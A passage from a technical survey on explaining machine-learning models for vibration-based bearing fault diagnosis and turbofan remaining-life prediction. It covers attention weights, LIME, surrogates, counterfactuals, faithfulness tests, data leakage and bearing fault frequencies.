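A Transformer usually runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and many plots show their average. If one head gives two time steps weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each. But the later layers may barely use the second head, and then the first time step matters much more than the plot shows.

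Stacking layers causes a different problem, because after one layer each position holds a mixture of the whole window, so a weight in the next layer no longer refers to a single reading. Attention rollout tries to correct for this by multiplying the layers' attention matrices. Sarpong and Commey give the formula as the product of (A + I) / 2 over all layers, where A is a layer's attention matrix and the identity matrix I represents the connection that carries each position's signal past the layer unchanged.

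For example, suppose a window has two time steps. In the first layer, step 1 attends only to itself, while step 2 places an attention weight of 0.8 on step 1 and 0.2 on itself. In the second layer, step 2 places 0.1 on step 1 and 0.9 on itself. Step 1 accounts for 10% of what reaches step 2 in a plot of the last layer alone, but 43% under rollout.

Rollout is still incomplete because it counts all heads equally and overlooks the nonlinear parts of the network, as *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out. It also leaves out the values, so it would still rank the zero-valued reading in the earlier example first. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout only to describe how attention spreads through the layers and advises against treating attention weights in general as faithful attributions or causal explanations.

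In many maintenance models, attention weights cannot identify individual sensors. Abdullah (2026), in *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model*, predicts the remaining life of simulated turbofan engines from 17 inputs over 30 cycles. Convolutional layers first mix the 17 inputs into 128 new features. A recurrent network then reads the sequence forwards and backwards, and the attention layer assigns one weight to each cycle. Each weight therefore applies to all the sensors together, and it indicates timing only roughly because each cycle's features also carry information from the cycles around it.

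Abdullah calls the resulting heatmaps directly actionable for maintenance engineers. In all five engines shown, however, the highest weights fall on the most recent five to ten cycles. A life prediction can reasonably depend on recent data, but a pattern that looks the same for every engine does not help a technician choose which part to open. Attention can point to a sensor only if the network keeps the sensors separate and assigns weights across them.

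### Comparing attention with bearing physics

*Attention-embedded Quadratic Network (Qttention) for Effective and Interpretable Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to check attention against physics. The network uses quadratic neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of the input and add a weighted sum of its squares. Rearranging this expression gives the input multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. The researchers treat that factor as a kind of attention and plot the size of its gradient. They don't apply a softmax, so the values are not shares of a total.

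They then computed the envelope spectrum of each map, which shows how often bursts recur, and compared it with the rates at which balls strike a damaged spot. For an outer-ring fault, the map kept the fault frequency and its first two multiples but suppressed the shaft frequency. This suppression is the most useful result, because a map that merely copied the signal would have kept the shaft frequency too. The maps also raised a simple classifier's accuracy on the team's own bearing data from 66% with the raw signals to 81%.

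However, the envelope comparison used maps from the first layer only. They show what that layer emphasized, which later layers might have used or discarded. The classifier test has the same limitation. It shows that the maps contain information about the fault, but not that the network based its diagnosis on that information.

*Progressive Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026) feeds a Transformer patches of the signal, calculated features and entries from a knowledge graph (a structured store of facts about bearings). The attention weights from the graph to the signal patches ranged from 0.106 to 0.118 and were higher for ambiguous patterns. The paper interprets this to mean that the network uses domain knowledge most when the data are least clear. A difference of about 0.01 is weak support for that conclusion, particularly since the weights come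 from one layer and are averages over six heads.

The other approach is to build the physics into the network instead of looking for it afterwards. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review, describes a network whose first layer contains simulated vibrations of an ideal bearing fault instead of learned filters. Another network generates waves at the fault frequencies of the inner ring, outer ring and balls. An engineer knows in advance what such a layer responds to, but later layers can still combine the responses in ways that are hard to follow.

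### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Most of the debate over whether attention weights explain predictions concerns language models. Jain and Wallace argue in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and different weights should produce a different prediction. Their experiments cast doubt on whether either condition holds. Randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output very little, so quite different heatmaps could have accompanied the same prediction.

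Serrano and Smith took trained text classifiers and set the attention weights of selected words to zero. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that the most attended words generally had more influence than the least attended ones, but the researchers had to zero many weights before the classifier changed its decision.

Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention by criticizing the shuffling test. A network learns its attention weights together with all its other weights, so replacing only the attention weights afterwards creates a combination that training never produced. They argued that a fairer test is to train a whole network to make the same predictions with different attention. This proved difficult, and the outcome depended on the task. They also copied learned attention weights into a simpler network, which performed significantly better with them than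 without them, so the weights had evidently captured something useful. They concluded that attention can be one of several possible explanations.

*CVTA* (2026) offers some newer support from time series. Its model, designed for irregularly sampled data, assigns attention across variables. Setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero clearly worsened the model's predictions. This supports the claim that the model needs those variables, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the weights are faithful. The experiment does not establish whether the variable ranked first matters more than the one ranked third, or whether either raised or lowered the prediction.

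The result can also depend on the test. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four networks to recognize defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, then blanked out the pixels that each network's explanation ranked most important. Confidence fell much faster for a Transformer explained by rollout than for the other three networks, which were explained by Grad-CAM. The order reversed when the team blurred the pixels instead. A third method, which masks random parts of the image and needs only the model's output, did better than both in the blanking test.

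The stronger case is against using attention weights to show a technician which reading raised an alarm. Lopardo and colleagues mathematically derived the attention, gradient and LIME explanations of the same small network and found that the gradient and LIME explanations capture more useful information. An attention weight leaves out the value it multiplies and everything the network does afterwards. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* found attention only weakly faithful to the model on simulated engine data, and it recommends plotting the weights over time but never using them to single out a sensor.

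### LIME: a simple model around one alarm

The word "surrogate" has two meanings in engineering. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a fast model that replaces an expensive simulation and may be opaque. In explainable AI, a surrogate is a readable model that imitates an opaque one, either near a single case or across all cases.

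LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a surrogate around one case. For a vibration alarm, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the recording's frequency spectrum into, say, 20 bands.
2. Make several hundred altered copies, replacing a random selection of bands in each with noise, zeros or the average of the data set.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its fault score.
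4. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which bands are intact.

The last two steps amount to choosing the coefficients w that minimize

Σ π(z) [ f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ ]² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

Each zᵢ is 1 if band i is intact and 0 otherwise, f(z) is the model's score for the altered copy, and π(z) is the copy's closeness to the original. The last term keeps the coefficients small. A large positive wᵢ means band i raised the score.

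The pump model from the previous section, f = v + t + vt, shows how much the closeness weights affect LIME's coefficients. The alarm scores 5 with both readings present, 2 with vibration alone, 1 with temperature alone and 0 with neither. If all four versions count equally and λ is zero, the best linear fit gives vibration a coefficient of 3 and temperature 2, the same as their Shapley values. If each removed reading halves a version's weight, the coefficients become 3.33 and 2.33. As the weight given to versions with removed readings shrinks further, the coefficients approach the occlusion scores, 4 and 3. No weighting is correct in itself, so an engineer who reports LIME coefficients should also report the weighting.

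Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, found that LIME's results for vibration spectra depended heavily on the number of segments and features, so they averaged the maps from many settings. They also replaced bands in one class with the same bands from the other class, instead of with noise or zeros, and applied LIME to the whole data set at once.

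To test their version of LIME, they created signals for which they knew what distinguished the classes. Each signal contained a tone of rising frequency and two constant tones. In one class they clipped the rising tone, adding frequencies at multiples of the original, which distinguished that class. The method highlighted the region where these extra frequencies appear and ignored the constant tones. But the highlighted bands were broad, and because the method explained the data set as a whole, it could not explain an individual recording.

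The 2024 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* lists uses of LIME for chillers, bearings and solar panels. For vibration data, engineers should compute LIME, like other attributions, on frequencies rather than on the raw waveform. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) shows a LIME map of individual vibration readings and describes it as hard for people to interpret.

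### Surrogates for a whole model

A global surrogate imitates the complex model across all its inputs. Engineers run the model on a large set of recordings, save its outputs and train a short decision tree or list of rules to reproduce them, whether or not they were correct. A resulting rule might be "alarm if the vibration is above 7 mm/s and the bearing is more than 20 degrees warmer than its surroundings".

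The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model agree. It can be badly misleading when alarms are rare. Suppose a model raises an alarm in 300 of 10,000 cases, or 3%. A surrogate that always returns "healthy" agrees with it 97% of the time and explains none of the alarms. Now suppose a decision tree reproduces 240 of the 300 alarms and adds 60 that the model did not raise:

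| Surrogate | Overall agreement | Agreement on the model's alarms | Average of agreement on alarms and healthy cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "healthy" | 97.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Decision tree | 98.8% | 80% | 89.7% |

Overall agreement makes the two look almost equally good. Jia and colleagues had the same problem with accuracy because about 85% of their labelled wafers had no defect, so they chose measures that weight each class equally. For a surrogate, engineers should report the share of the model's alarms that the surrogate reproduces and the share of the surrogate's alarms that the model also raised, both of which are 80% for this tree.

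Engineers should also measure agreement between the surrogate and the model near the decision boundary, where a small change in the readings would change the model's output. For example, they can select recordings to which the model assigns a fault probability between 40% and 60%. If there are too few, they can blend a healthy recording with a faulty one in small steps and compare the points at which the model and the surrogate switch from healthy to faulty, although some blends will be physically unrealistic. The test recordings should come from machines that were not used to train the surrogate, because near-identical recordings from the same machine would inflate the agreement.

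A surrogate can have high fidelity on alarms and still use different evidence from the model. For example, if the cooling fan's hum always accompanies the bearing's knocks in the recordings, a tree could match the model perfectly by using the hum as a shortcut while the model responds to the knocks, or the other way round. Only recordings in which the hum and the knocks occur separately can reveal the difference.

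Using the rules as the model itself avoids the problem. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree of 411 rules that predicts the remaining life of simulated engines from 13 average readings per flight cycle. The tree estimates the health of each component, then damage, then remaining life. The team trained the component layers on physical targets and froze them before training the rest to predict remaining life, so the later training could not change what "compressor health" meant. The typical prediction error was 11.5 cycles across all fault types. Reading all 411 rules after an alarm would be impractical, but an engineer can follow the ones that apply to the component in question.

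### The smallest change that would cancel the alarm

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the model to return another result. Suppose the pump model raises an alarm whenever its score exceeds 4. At the time of the alarm, vibration is 2, temperature is 1 and the score is 5. If only one reading may change, either of these would cancel the alarm:

- vibration falls from 2 to 1.5, giving 1.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 4
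- temperature falls from 1 to 0.67, giving 2 + 0.67 + 1.33 = 4

The temperature change is smaller, so the counterfactual is "no alarm if the bearing had been one-third cooler". This is correct about the model, but a technician who acted on it by pointing a fan at the bearing would stop the alarm without repairing the pit in the outer ring.

*ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual requirements for a counterfactual. The change must alter the prediction, preferably with high confidence. It should also be small, affect few features and produce an input that resembles real data. The last requirement is difficult to meet for sensor recordings, because changing isolated points creates a signal that no machine would emit. The method therefore changes broader properties, such as the overall scale of a signal or the content of a frequency band. It was tested on human movement,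 heart recordings and other general data sets, so its value for machine faults is unproven. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) reports that machinery researchers have also used counterfactuals to improve diagnostic models, for instance where labelled faults are scarce.

*SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to remaining life. It looks for changes to a vehicle's recent data that would make the model predict, say, 20% more life. Some inputs can be edited, while others stay fixed, such as environmental conditions that no operator can control. The software searches for a small, smooth edit that reaches the target prediction without moving far from the training data. It then undoes the edit one feature at a time, keeping only the changes needed to reach the target.

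The team tested this on simulated engines and on records from Scania trucks. For truck 18655, changing three of eight activity counters over the last 20 readouts raised the model's prediction from 77 more cycles to 97. Edits this small were unusual. At a target of 5% more life, the method succeeded for only 38% of the trucks, and the average edit changed 84% of the editable inputs. At a target of 50%, it succeeded for 15%.

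An edit counted as successful if the same model predicted a longer component life from the edited data. No one tested this prediction by driving a truck differently and measuring how long the component lasted. The edited counters also describe past activity, so using them as advice further assumes that driving differently from now on would have the effect the model predicts.

A counterfactual on a sensor reading is even further from a repair instruction. The reading is usually a symptom, and changing a symptom does not change its cause. A real repair would also alter several readings together, while the smallest edit may alter just one. A model trained on recordings may not contain the knowledge of cause and effect needed to predict what a repair would do. Counterfactuals are more useful for checking the model. If a tiny change in room temperature would cancel a bearing alarm, an engineer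 has good reason to distrust the alarm or the model.

### Similar past cases

A technician may find it easier to compare an alarm with a past one than to interpret a list of coefficients. Hamilton and Ali describe case-based reasoning as retrieving solutions to similar past problems and adapting them. Maintenance software could find the five past recordings most similar to the current one and display them with their work orders. Some networks have such comparisons built in. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* mentions one that identifies structural damage by comparing ultrasonic waves with prototypes, which are typical examples of each class.

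Retrieving the most similar recording with a different label, called the nearest unlike neighbour, is also useful. Jutte and colleagues use it as the starting point for their counterfactuals. The neighbour is a real recording, so it cannot contain an impossible combination of readings, and the technician can see how a healthy machine in nearly the same state differed.

Software that retrieves similar cases needs a suitable measure of similarity. Two recordings of the same pitted bearing can look very different point by point if they start at different moments between knocks, so comparing spectra is safer. To explain the model's decision, though, the software should compare the network's internal features. Otherwise, it may retrieve cases that look alike to an engineer but that the model treats differently.

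Unlike sensor data, past cases can include a record of what the technician found and did. Their usefulness depends on the quality of that record, and an entry such as "Bearing replaced, alarm cleared" does not identify the root cause. Showing several matches, including those with different confirmed causes, gives the technician a list of possibilities to test, while a technician who sees only the closest match could mistake its cause for the diagnosis.

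## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Every attribution method returns a map, whether or not the highlighted readings affected the alarm. Engineers therefore need to test the map's faithfulness, which is how well it describes what the model uses. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how well the map matches what an engineer expects. A map that highlights a bearing's fault frequency is plausible even if the model ignored that frequency.

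### Removing and restoring the top cells

A deletion test ranks the cells of a map by score, replaces the highest-ranked ones with a baseline value and records how far the model's output moves. Repeating this with more and more cells gives a curve. An insertion test starts from the baseline, restores the cells in the same order and records how soon the output returns to its original value. If the map is faithful, the output moves quickly in both tests, after only a few cells have changed.

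Removing any part of a signal tends to change the output, so the curve needs a control. The usual one removes the same number of cells in random order. Suppose an alarm score of 10 is the sum of four cells that contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1:

| Cells removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score, correct ranking | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score, average of random rankings | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
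| Score, reversed ranking | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

A map fails if its curve stays close to the random one. If the score falls more slowly than in the random case, the map has ranked the least important cells first. Hsu and colleagues used a random control for their circuit-breaker maps. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) adds a significance test of whether the gap between the two curves, averaged over 30 sales series, differs from zero. The same procedure would also work for predictions of remaining life, which, like sales forecasts, are numbers rather than classes.

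The output may change only because the altered recording is unlike the training data, as with impossible combinations of sensor readings. Sarpong and Commey cite Hooker and colleagues, who found that this effect can fully explain why a map appears faithful. A stricter test also removes the top cells from the training data, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy, but it takes a great deal of computation. Repeating the deletion test with a second replacement value, such as readings from a healthy recording, takes less. In the wafer-inspection study by Jia and colleagues, the ranking of the networks reversed when blurring was used instead of blanking, so a result that holds for only one replacement value is weak.

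The test can also favour one method. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) studied models that detect faults from machine sounds. It removed one frequency band at a time and compared the change in the prediction with that band's attribution. The rank correlation for Integrated Gradients was 0.53. Occlusion did well, but the paper points out that occlusion computes its scores in much the same way as the test.

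### Adding noise

A stability test adds a little noise to the readings and recomputes the map. The usual measure of similarity between the two maps is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they rank the cells in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The result is bad if the map changes a lot while the prediction barely changes.

Suppose an alarm score equals the higher of two temperatures, 80.1 and 80.0 degrees. The gradient assigns all the importance to the first sensor. If noise raises the second reading to 80.2, all the importance shifts to the second sensor, although the score has risen by only 0.1. Sarpong and Commey explain that this happens in many networks because they are made up of straight-line pieces, so the output changes smoothly while the gradient jumps from one piece to the next. Researchers have constructed tiny disturbances that leave the prediction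 nearly unchanged but rearrange the importance map.

*LiteInception* argues that when noise is heavy enough to destroy the features of a fault, a faithful explanation map should spread out instead of staying focused on the same sensors and moments. Engineers can test with both light and heavy noise by starting at the noise level in the sensor's data sheet and raising it until the model no longer recognises the fault.

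Some methods also give different explanations for the same input without added noise, because they rely on random samples. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023), an early attempt to score explanations in this field, measured this variation separately from stability. Engineers using KernelSHAP or LIME should run the method several times on the same recording before adding noise.

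### Retraining the model

Engineers can test explanations by training the same neural network twice, from different random starting weights. The two copies may be equally accurate, but their weights will differ. Engineers then use each copy to produce explanation maps for the same alarms. The explanations do poorly on this test if the copies agree on an alarm but their maps highlight different sensors.

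*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared maps from pairs of models that predicted the same class for the same input. Changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between maps more than changing the order of the training data did. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites earlier work that found SHAP and Integrated Gradients volatile when models are retrained.

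Two copies of a model can produce different maps even when each map is faithful to its own copy. For example, if two temperature sensors always give the same reading, one copy may learn to use the first sensor and the other copy the second. The choice of sensor then depends on chance in training, so it should not determine which part a technician opens. It would be safer to train several copies and highlight only the cells that rank high in most of their maps.

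### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic check in 2018. It replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the map. This removes everything the network learned about faults, so a map that hardly changes mostly reflects the input signal. Sarpong and Commey cite guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, as one that fails. They also describe a companion check that trains a network on shuffled labels. A method must pass such checks to be credible, but passing them does not show that its maps are faithful.

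The outcome of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, which suggests failure, but its top 10% of cells had an overlap of only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when their peaks are in different places. For machine data, the overlap of the top cells is also closer to what a technician would act on.

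Part of a map can also come from how the method divides up the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that LIME and KernelSHAP maps of two randomised networks still had a structural similarity of about 0.86 to the original maps, although their rankings had little in common. Both methods used patches computed from the image, and the outlines of these patches remained in the maps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, compares the maps of the trained and randomised models with each other and with the input. The same comparison would show whether a vibration map mostly copies the spectrum.

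### The C-MAPSS results

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (October 2026) applied deletion, insertion, noise and retraining tests to C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated turbofan data. The researchers trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence one step at a time) and a small Transformer. Each network predicted an engine's remaining life, capped at 125 flight cycles, from its last 30 cycles. On FD001, the subset with one operating condition and one type of fault, the typical error was 18.7 cycles for the convolutional network, 15.5 for the LSTM and 16.1 for the Transformer.

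The team tested the explanations on 40 FD001 engines. A cell in these maps is one sensor at one flight cycle.

| Test | Integrated Gradients (LSTM) | Occlusion (LSTM) | Attention (Transformer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in predicted life after removing the top 20% of cells | 35.8 cycles | 35.3 cycles | 12.6 cycles |
| Distance from the original prediction after restoring only the top 20% | 11.7 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 39.1 cycles |
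| Rank correlation under 5% noise | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Rank correlation between two training seeds | 0.634 | 0.559 | Not reported |

Attention did worst in the deletion and insertion tests but was as stable under noise as the other two methods, so stability under noise is no evidence of faithfulness. The noise was also mild, since "5%" refers to a standard deviation of 0.05 on standardized readings, or a twentieth of each sensor's usual spread. For a bearing temperature that averages 70 degrees with a standard deviation of 4, that would be 0.2 degrees, whereas 5% of the reading itself would be 3.5 degrees.

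Retraining changed the maps much more. By squared correlation, the two LSTMs' rankings shared about 40% of their variation for Integrated Gradients and 31% for occlusion. Hamilton and Ali list sensitivity to noise and to the network's starting weights among the weaknesses of heatmaps, but on these engines only retraining caused a problem.

The gap between attention and the other two methods is hard to interpret because the team tested attention on a Transformer and the others on an LSTM, and the Transformer may react less to missing data. Attention also scored whole flight cycles, as in Abdullah's model, so it could not pick out individual sensors. Removing its top 20% meant removing six whole cycles, and neighbouring cycles may have carried much of the same information. The deletion test also set cells to zero, which was the baseline for Integrated Gradients and the replacement value for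 occlusion, so it probably favoured those two methods.

The study reports no random-ranking control, so it is unclear whether attention's 12.6 cycles are better than chance, or how far the other two methods exceed chance. It also reports no test with randomised weights, and its seed correlations come from only one pair of LSTMs.

A smaller follow-up used 20 engines each from FD002 and FD004, which have six operating conditions. Removing the 20% of cells ranked highest by Integrated Gradients changed the predicted life by 42 cycles on FD002 and 35 on FD004. For occlusion, the changes were 61 and 52 cycles. The two methods therefore did not perform equally well on every dataset, although occlusion may have led partly because it is similar to the test. The recommendation to use either method instead of attention is reasonable for networks like these, but the results do not establish how large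 the difference is.

### Shortcuts and leaked test data

A map can pass all of these tests and still describe a model that relies on a shortcut. Laboratory recordings contain many possible shortcuts, such as the resonances of the test rig and the small irregularities that distinguish each bearing from others of the same type. A model can also predict the label from the load if the damaged bearings ran under heavier loads. Room temperature and sensor mounting can make recordings differ between sessions, and the healthy recordings of Hsu and colleagues formed separate clusters by day.

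Accuracy tests miss such shortcuts if the test data contain them too. This is a form of data leakage, in which a flaw in how researchers collect or divide the data makes a model look better than it is. In bearing research, it often happens when researchers cut long recordings into short pieces and divide the pieces randomly between training and testing. Testing the model on a load left out of training does not solve the problem if the same bearings ran at every load.

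Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, measured the effect by keeping each trained model fixed and changing only the test recordings. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model gives a recording with a certain fault a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 50%. These are the averages over fault types for a convolutional network trained on raw vibration:

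| Data set | Bearings absent from training | Same bearings, different recordings | Same recordings, later part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case Western Reserve (CWRU) | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Paderborn | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| Ottawa | 87% | 90% | Nearly 100% |

The CWRU and Paderborn recordings in the middle column came from operating conditions that were not in the training data. For Ottawa, only some of the test recordings came from bearings that were in the training data, which may be why the increase is small.

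Vieira and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which accuracy, a different metric from AUROC, fell from nearly 100% to about 40–60% after researchers split the data by bearing or by fault size. The stricter split also left fewer bearings for training, which could have caused part of the drop. Keeping the model fixed rules out that cause.

The researchers also found that the most heavily weighted internal features in one of the CWRU models took similar values for the same bearing at any load, but inconsistent values for other bearings with the same inner-ring or outer-ring fault. The model had learned to recognise individual bearings. This was an extreme case because the model had trained on only one recording per fault type. With 12 damaged bearings in training, the same kind of network scored between 63% and 75% on unseen bearings, depending on how the team prepared the signal. A random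 forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 85% using standard vibration measures. Leakage can therefore also lead engineers to choose the wrong model.

Data leakage remains common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 and found that eight split their data randomly, nine split it by operating condition and one did not describe its split. All but one of the papers reported results above 97%. Some data sets are hard to split cleanly. CWRU has only one configuration with healthy bearings at both ends of the motor, and *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) notes that any division of those recordings leaks. Vieira and colleagues left those recordings out and used the healthy bearing opposite each damaged one, training on the healthy bearings at one end of the motor and testing on those at the other.

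Splitting by bearing does not remove every shortcut. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) warns that fault type is correlated with the bearing's manufacturer in the Ottawa data, so a model could score well on unseen bearings by recognising the manufacturer. Models can also perform poorly at unfamiliar speeds. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports scores of only 25% and 27% on another public data set, JNU, when the test recordings came from speeds of 600 and 800 revolutions per minute that were absent from training. It obtained these scores after correcting a leak of overlapping pieces of the same recording between its training and test sets, which the accuracy figures alone had not revealed.

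### How a faithful map can expose or hide a shortcut

A faithful map exposes a shortcut if the shortcut occupies a distinct part of the input and somebody recognises it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes how explanations revealed that an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. In the pump example, the hum of a cooling fan would appear as a narrow band at the fan's frequency.

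A model can use even a suitable physical quantity as a shortcut. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) reports 100% accuracy for a model that monitors a dairy plant. The researchers had assigned the labels by applying a threshold to vibration strength, which was also one of the model's inputs. The paper acknowledges that the model therefore relies on this input to decide. An engineer would find an explanation that highlights vibration strength very plausible, but the model has only recovered the researchers' threshold.

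A map may not reveal a shortcut that lies in the same part of the spectrum as the fault. Suppose the knocks from a pitted bearing make the housing ring at 3,000 Hz, and the exact shape of that resonance also depends on how the bearing sits in its housing. One model might detect the repeated knocks and another might recognise the individual bearing, but both maps would highlight the band around 3,000 Hz without showing which pattern the model uses. A difference in load can be even harder to see because it may change the whole spectrum slightly.

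Training a model to produce more plausible maps does not reliably stop it from using shortcuts. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built images with three kinds of shortcut: a coloured patch, a typical background and a tint over the whole picture. Some of their training methods, which rewarded the network for placing its attributions on the object, raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Methods that changed the training images instead, for instance by showing the object alone, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. They worked best when the shortcut was separate from the object, and less well for the tint.

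The most direct test for a shortcut is to break its link with the fault. Engineers can record the healthy pump with the fan running and the damaged pump with it off, or move a damaged bearing to another housing. If the alarm changes with the fan or the housing instead of the damage, the model relies on the shortcut. When new recordings are impractical, they can run the model on the suspect frequency band alone and then on the signal without it. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly compared accuracy on images of the object alone with accuracy on images of the shortcut alone.

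Sarpong and Commey describe a way to test an explanation method by planting a shortcut in the training data. For vibration data, engineers could add a faint tone to most of the "damaged" training recordings, confirm that the model's alarms depend on it, and then check whether the method ranks the tone near the top. They should also check that the tone ranks much lower for a model that does not depend on it.

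### Prominent features attract attribution

The comparison with a second model matters because attribution methods can highlight a prominent feature whether or not it is useful. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. In the third, the training pictures had no watermarks.

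The networks in the first group did use the watermark. Their AUROC was 92% on pictures with the same pattern but fell to 79% when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If attribution scores reflected how informative a feature was, the watermark should have scored much higher for these networks than for the others.

All five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods assigned to that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network. The methods also gave the watermark much less importance when bright pixels had small numerical values instead of large ones.

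These results show that a high score is poor evidence that a feature helps to identify the class. They do not prove that the maps were unfaithful, because a network may respond to an uninformative watermark, for instance to cancel its effect on the part of the animal underneath. The researchers did not test machine data, but vibration signals also have prominent features, such as loud resonances and electrical hum. With Integrated Gradients, a loud component far from the baseline can score high even if the model is not very sensitive to it. A useful extra control for the deletion test is therefore to rank the cells only by their distance from the baseline. If that ranking does as well as the map, the map adds little to what a plot of the signal already shows.

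### What to file beside a heatmap

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* recommends filing three things when an engineer will read a heatmap next to a work order: the model's accuracy on the standard test engines, a deletion curve and the agreement between training seeds. If removing the top 20% of cells barely moves the prediction, the paper concludes, "the heatmap is a poster, not a diagnosis". Given the problems with leakage and missing controls, the minimum should be somewhat longer:

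1. The model's score on bearings or machines absent from training, with a sentence on how the team divided the data.
2. The output that the map explains, the method and its settings, and the baseline.
3. Deletion and insertion curves for the map and for random rankings.
4. The overlap of the top cells under realistic sensor noise, between several retrained copies, and between the trained model and one with random weights. The first two should be high and the last close to chance.
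5. The result of one test that separates the fault from the likeliest shortcut, or a note that nobody has run one.

Most of this evidence concerns the model as a whole, so engineers need to collect it again only when they retrain the model or move it to different machines. For an individual alarm, they can add a quick deletion test. They remove the highlighted cells from that recording and check whether the score falls more than it does when they remove the same number of random cells.

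## Reading explanations of vibration models in terms of machine parts

A heatmap that passes these tests still shows only which moments or frequencies in a recording mattered to the model, while a technician needs to know which part is damaged. For rolling bearings, engineers can calculate how often damage on each ring causes a knock and check whether the model responded to knocks at that rate.

### How often the balls strike a pit

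Take a ball bearing whose outer ring stays still in the housing while the inner ring turns with the shaft, fᵣ times a second. The balls roll between the two rings. A ball's centre moves at half the speed of the inner ring's surface, because the surface on its other side is not moving. The whole set of balls therefore circles the shaft at a little less than half the shaft speed:

(fᵣ / 2) × (1 − (d/D) cos α)

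Here d is the diameter of a ball, D is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and α is the contact angle, which is zero if the balls press straight outwards. On each circuit, all n balls pass a pit in the outer ring, so the impacts occur at

outer-ring frequency = (n/2) fᵣ (1 − (d/D) cos α)

A pit in the inner ring turns with the shaft and overtakes the slower balls. It meets them at a rate that depends on the difference between the two speeds:

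inner-ring frequency = (n/2) fᵣ (1 + (d/D) cos α)

Engineers call these the ball pass frequencies of the outer and inner ring (BPFO and BPFI). Their sum is n × fᵣ, the number of balls times the shaft speed, because the d/D terms cancel.

A bearing's outer-race and inner-race fault frequencies add up to the number of balls times the shaft speed, which gives a quick check on published figures. For the Case Western Reserve (CWRU) bearing at 30 turns a second, *CS-SHAP*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, gives 107.55 and 162.45 Hz. These add up to 270 Hz, or 9 × 30, so the bearing has nine balls, as NSK also lists for a bearing of this type, the 6205. A footnote in *CS-SHAP* gives 12 balls, which would put the frequencies at 143.4 and 216.6 Hz. The mistake affects how the paper interprets healthy recordings. It describes a strong tone at 360 Hz as the number of balls times the shaft speed, but with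 nine balls that product is 270 Hz, so the tone must have another origin.

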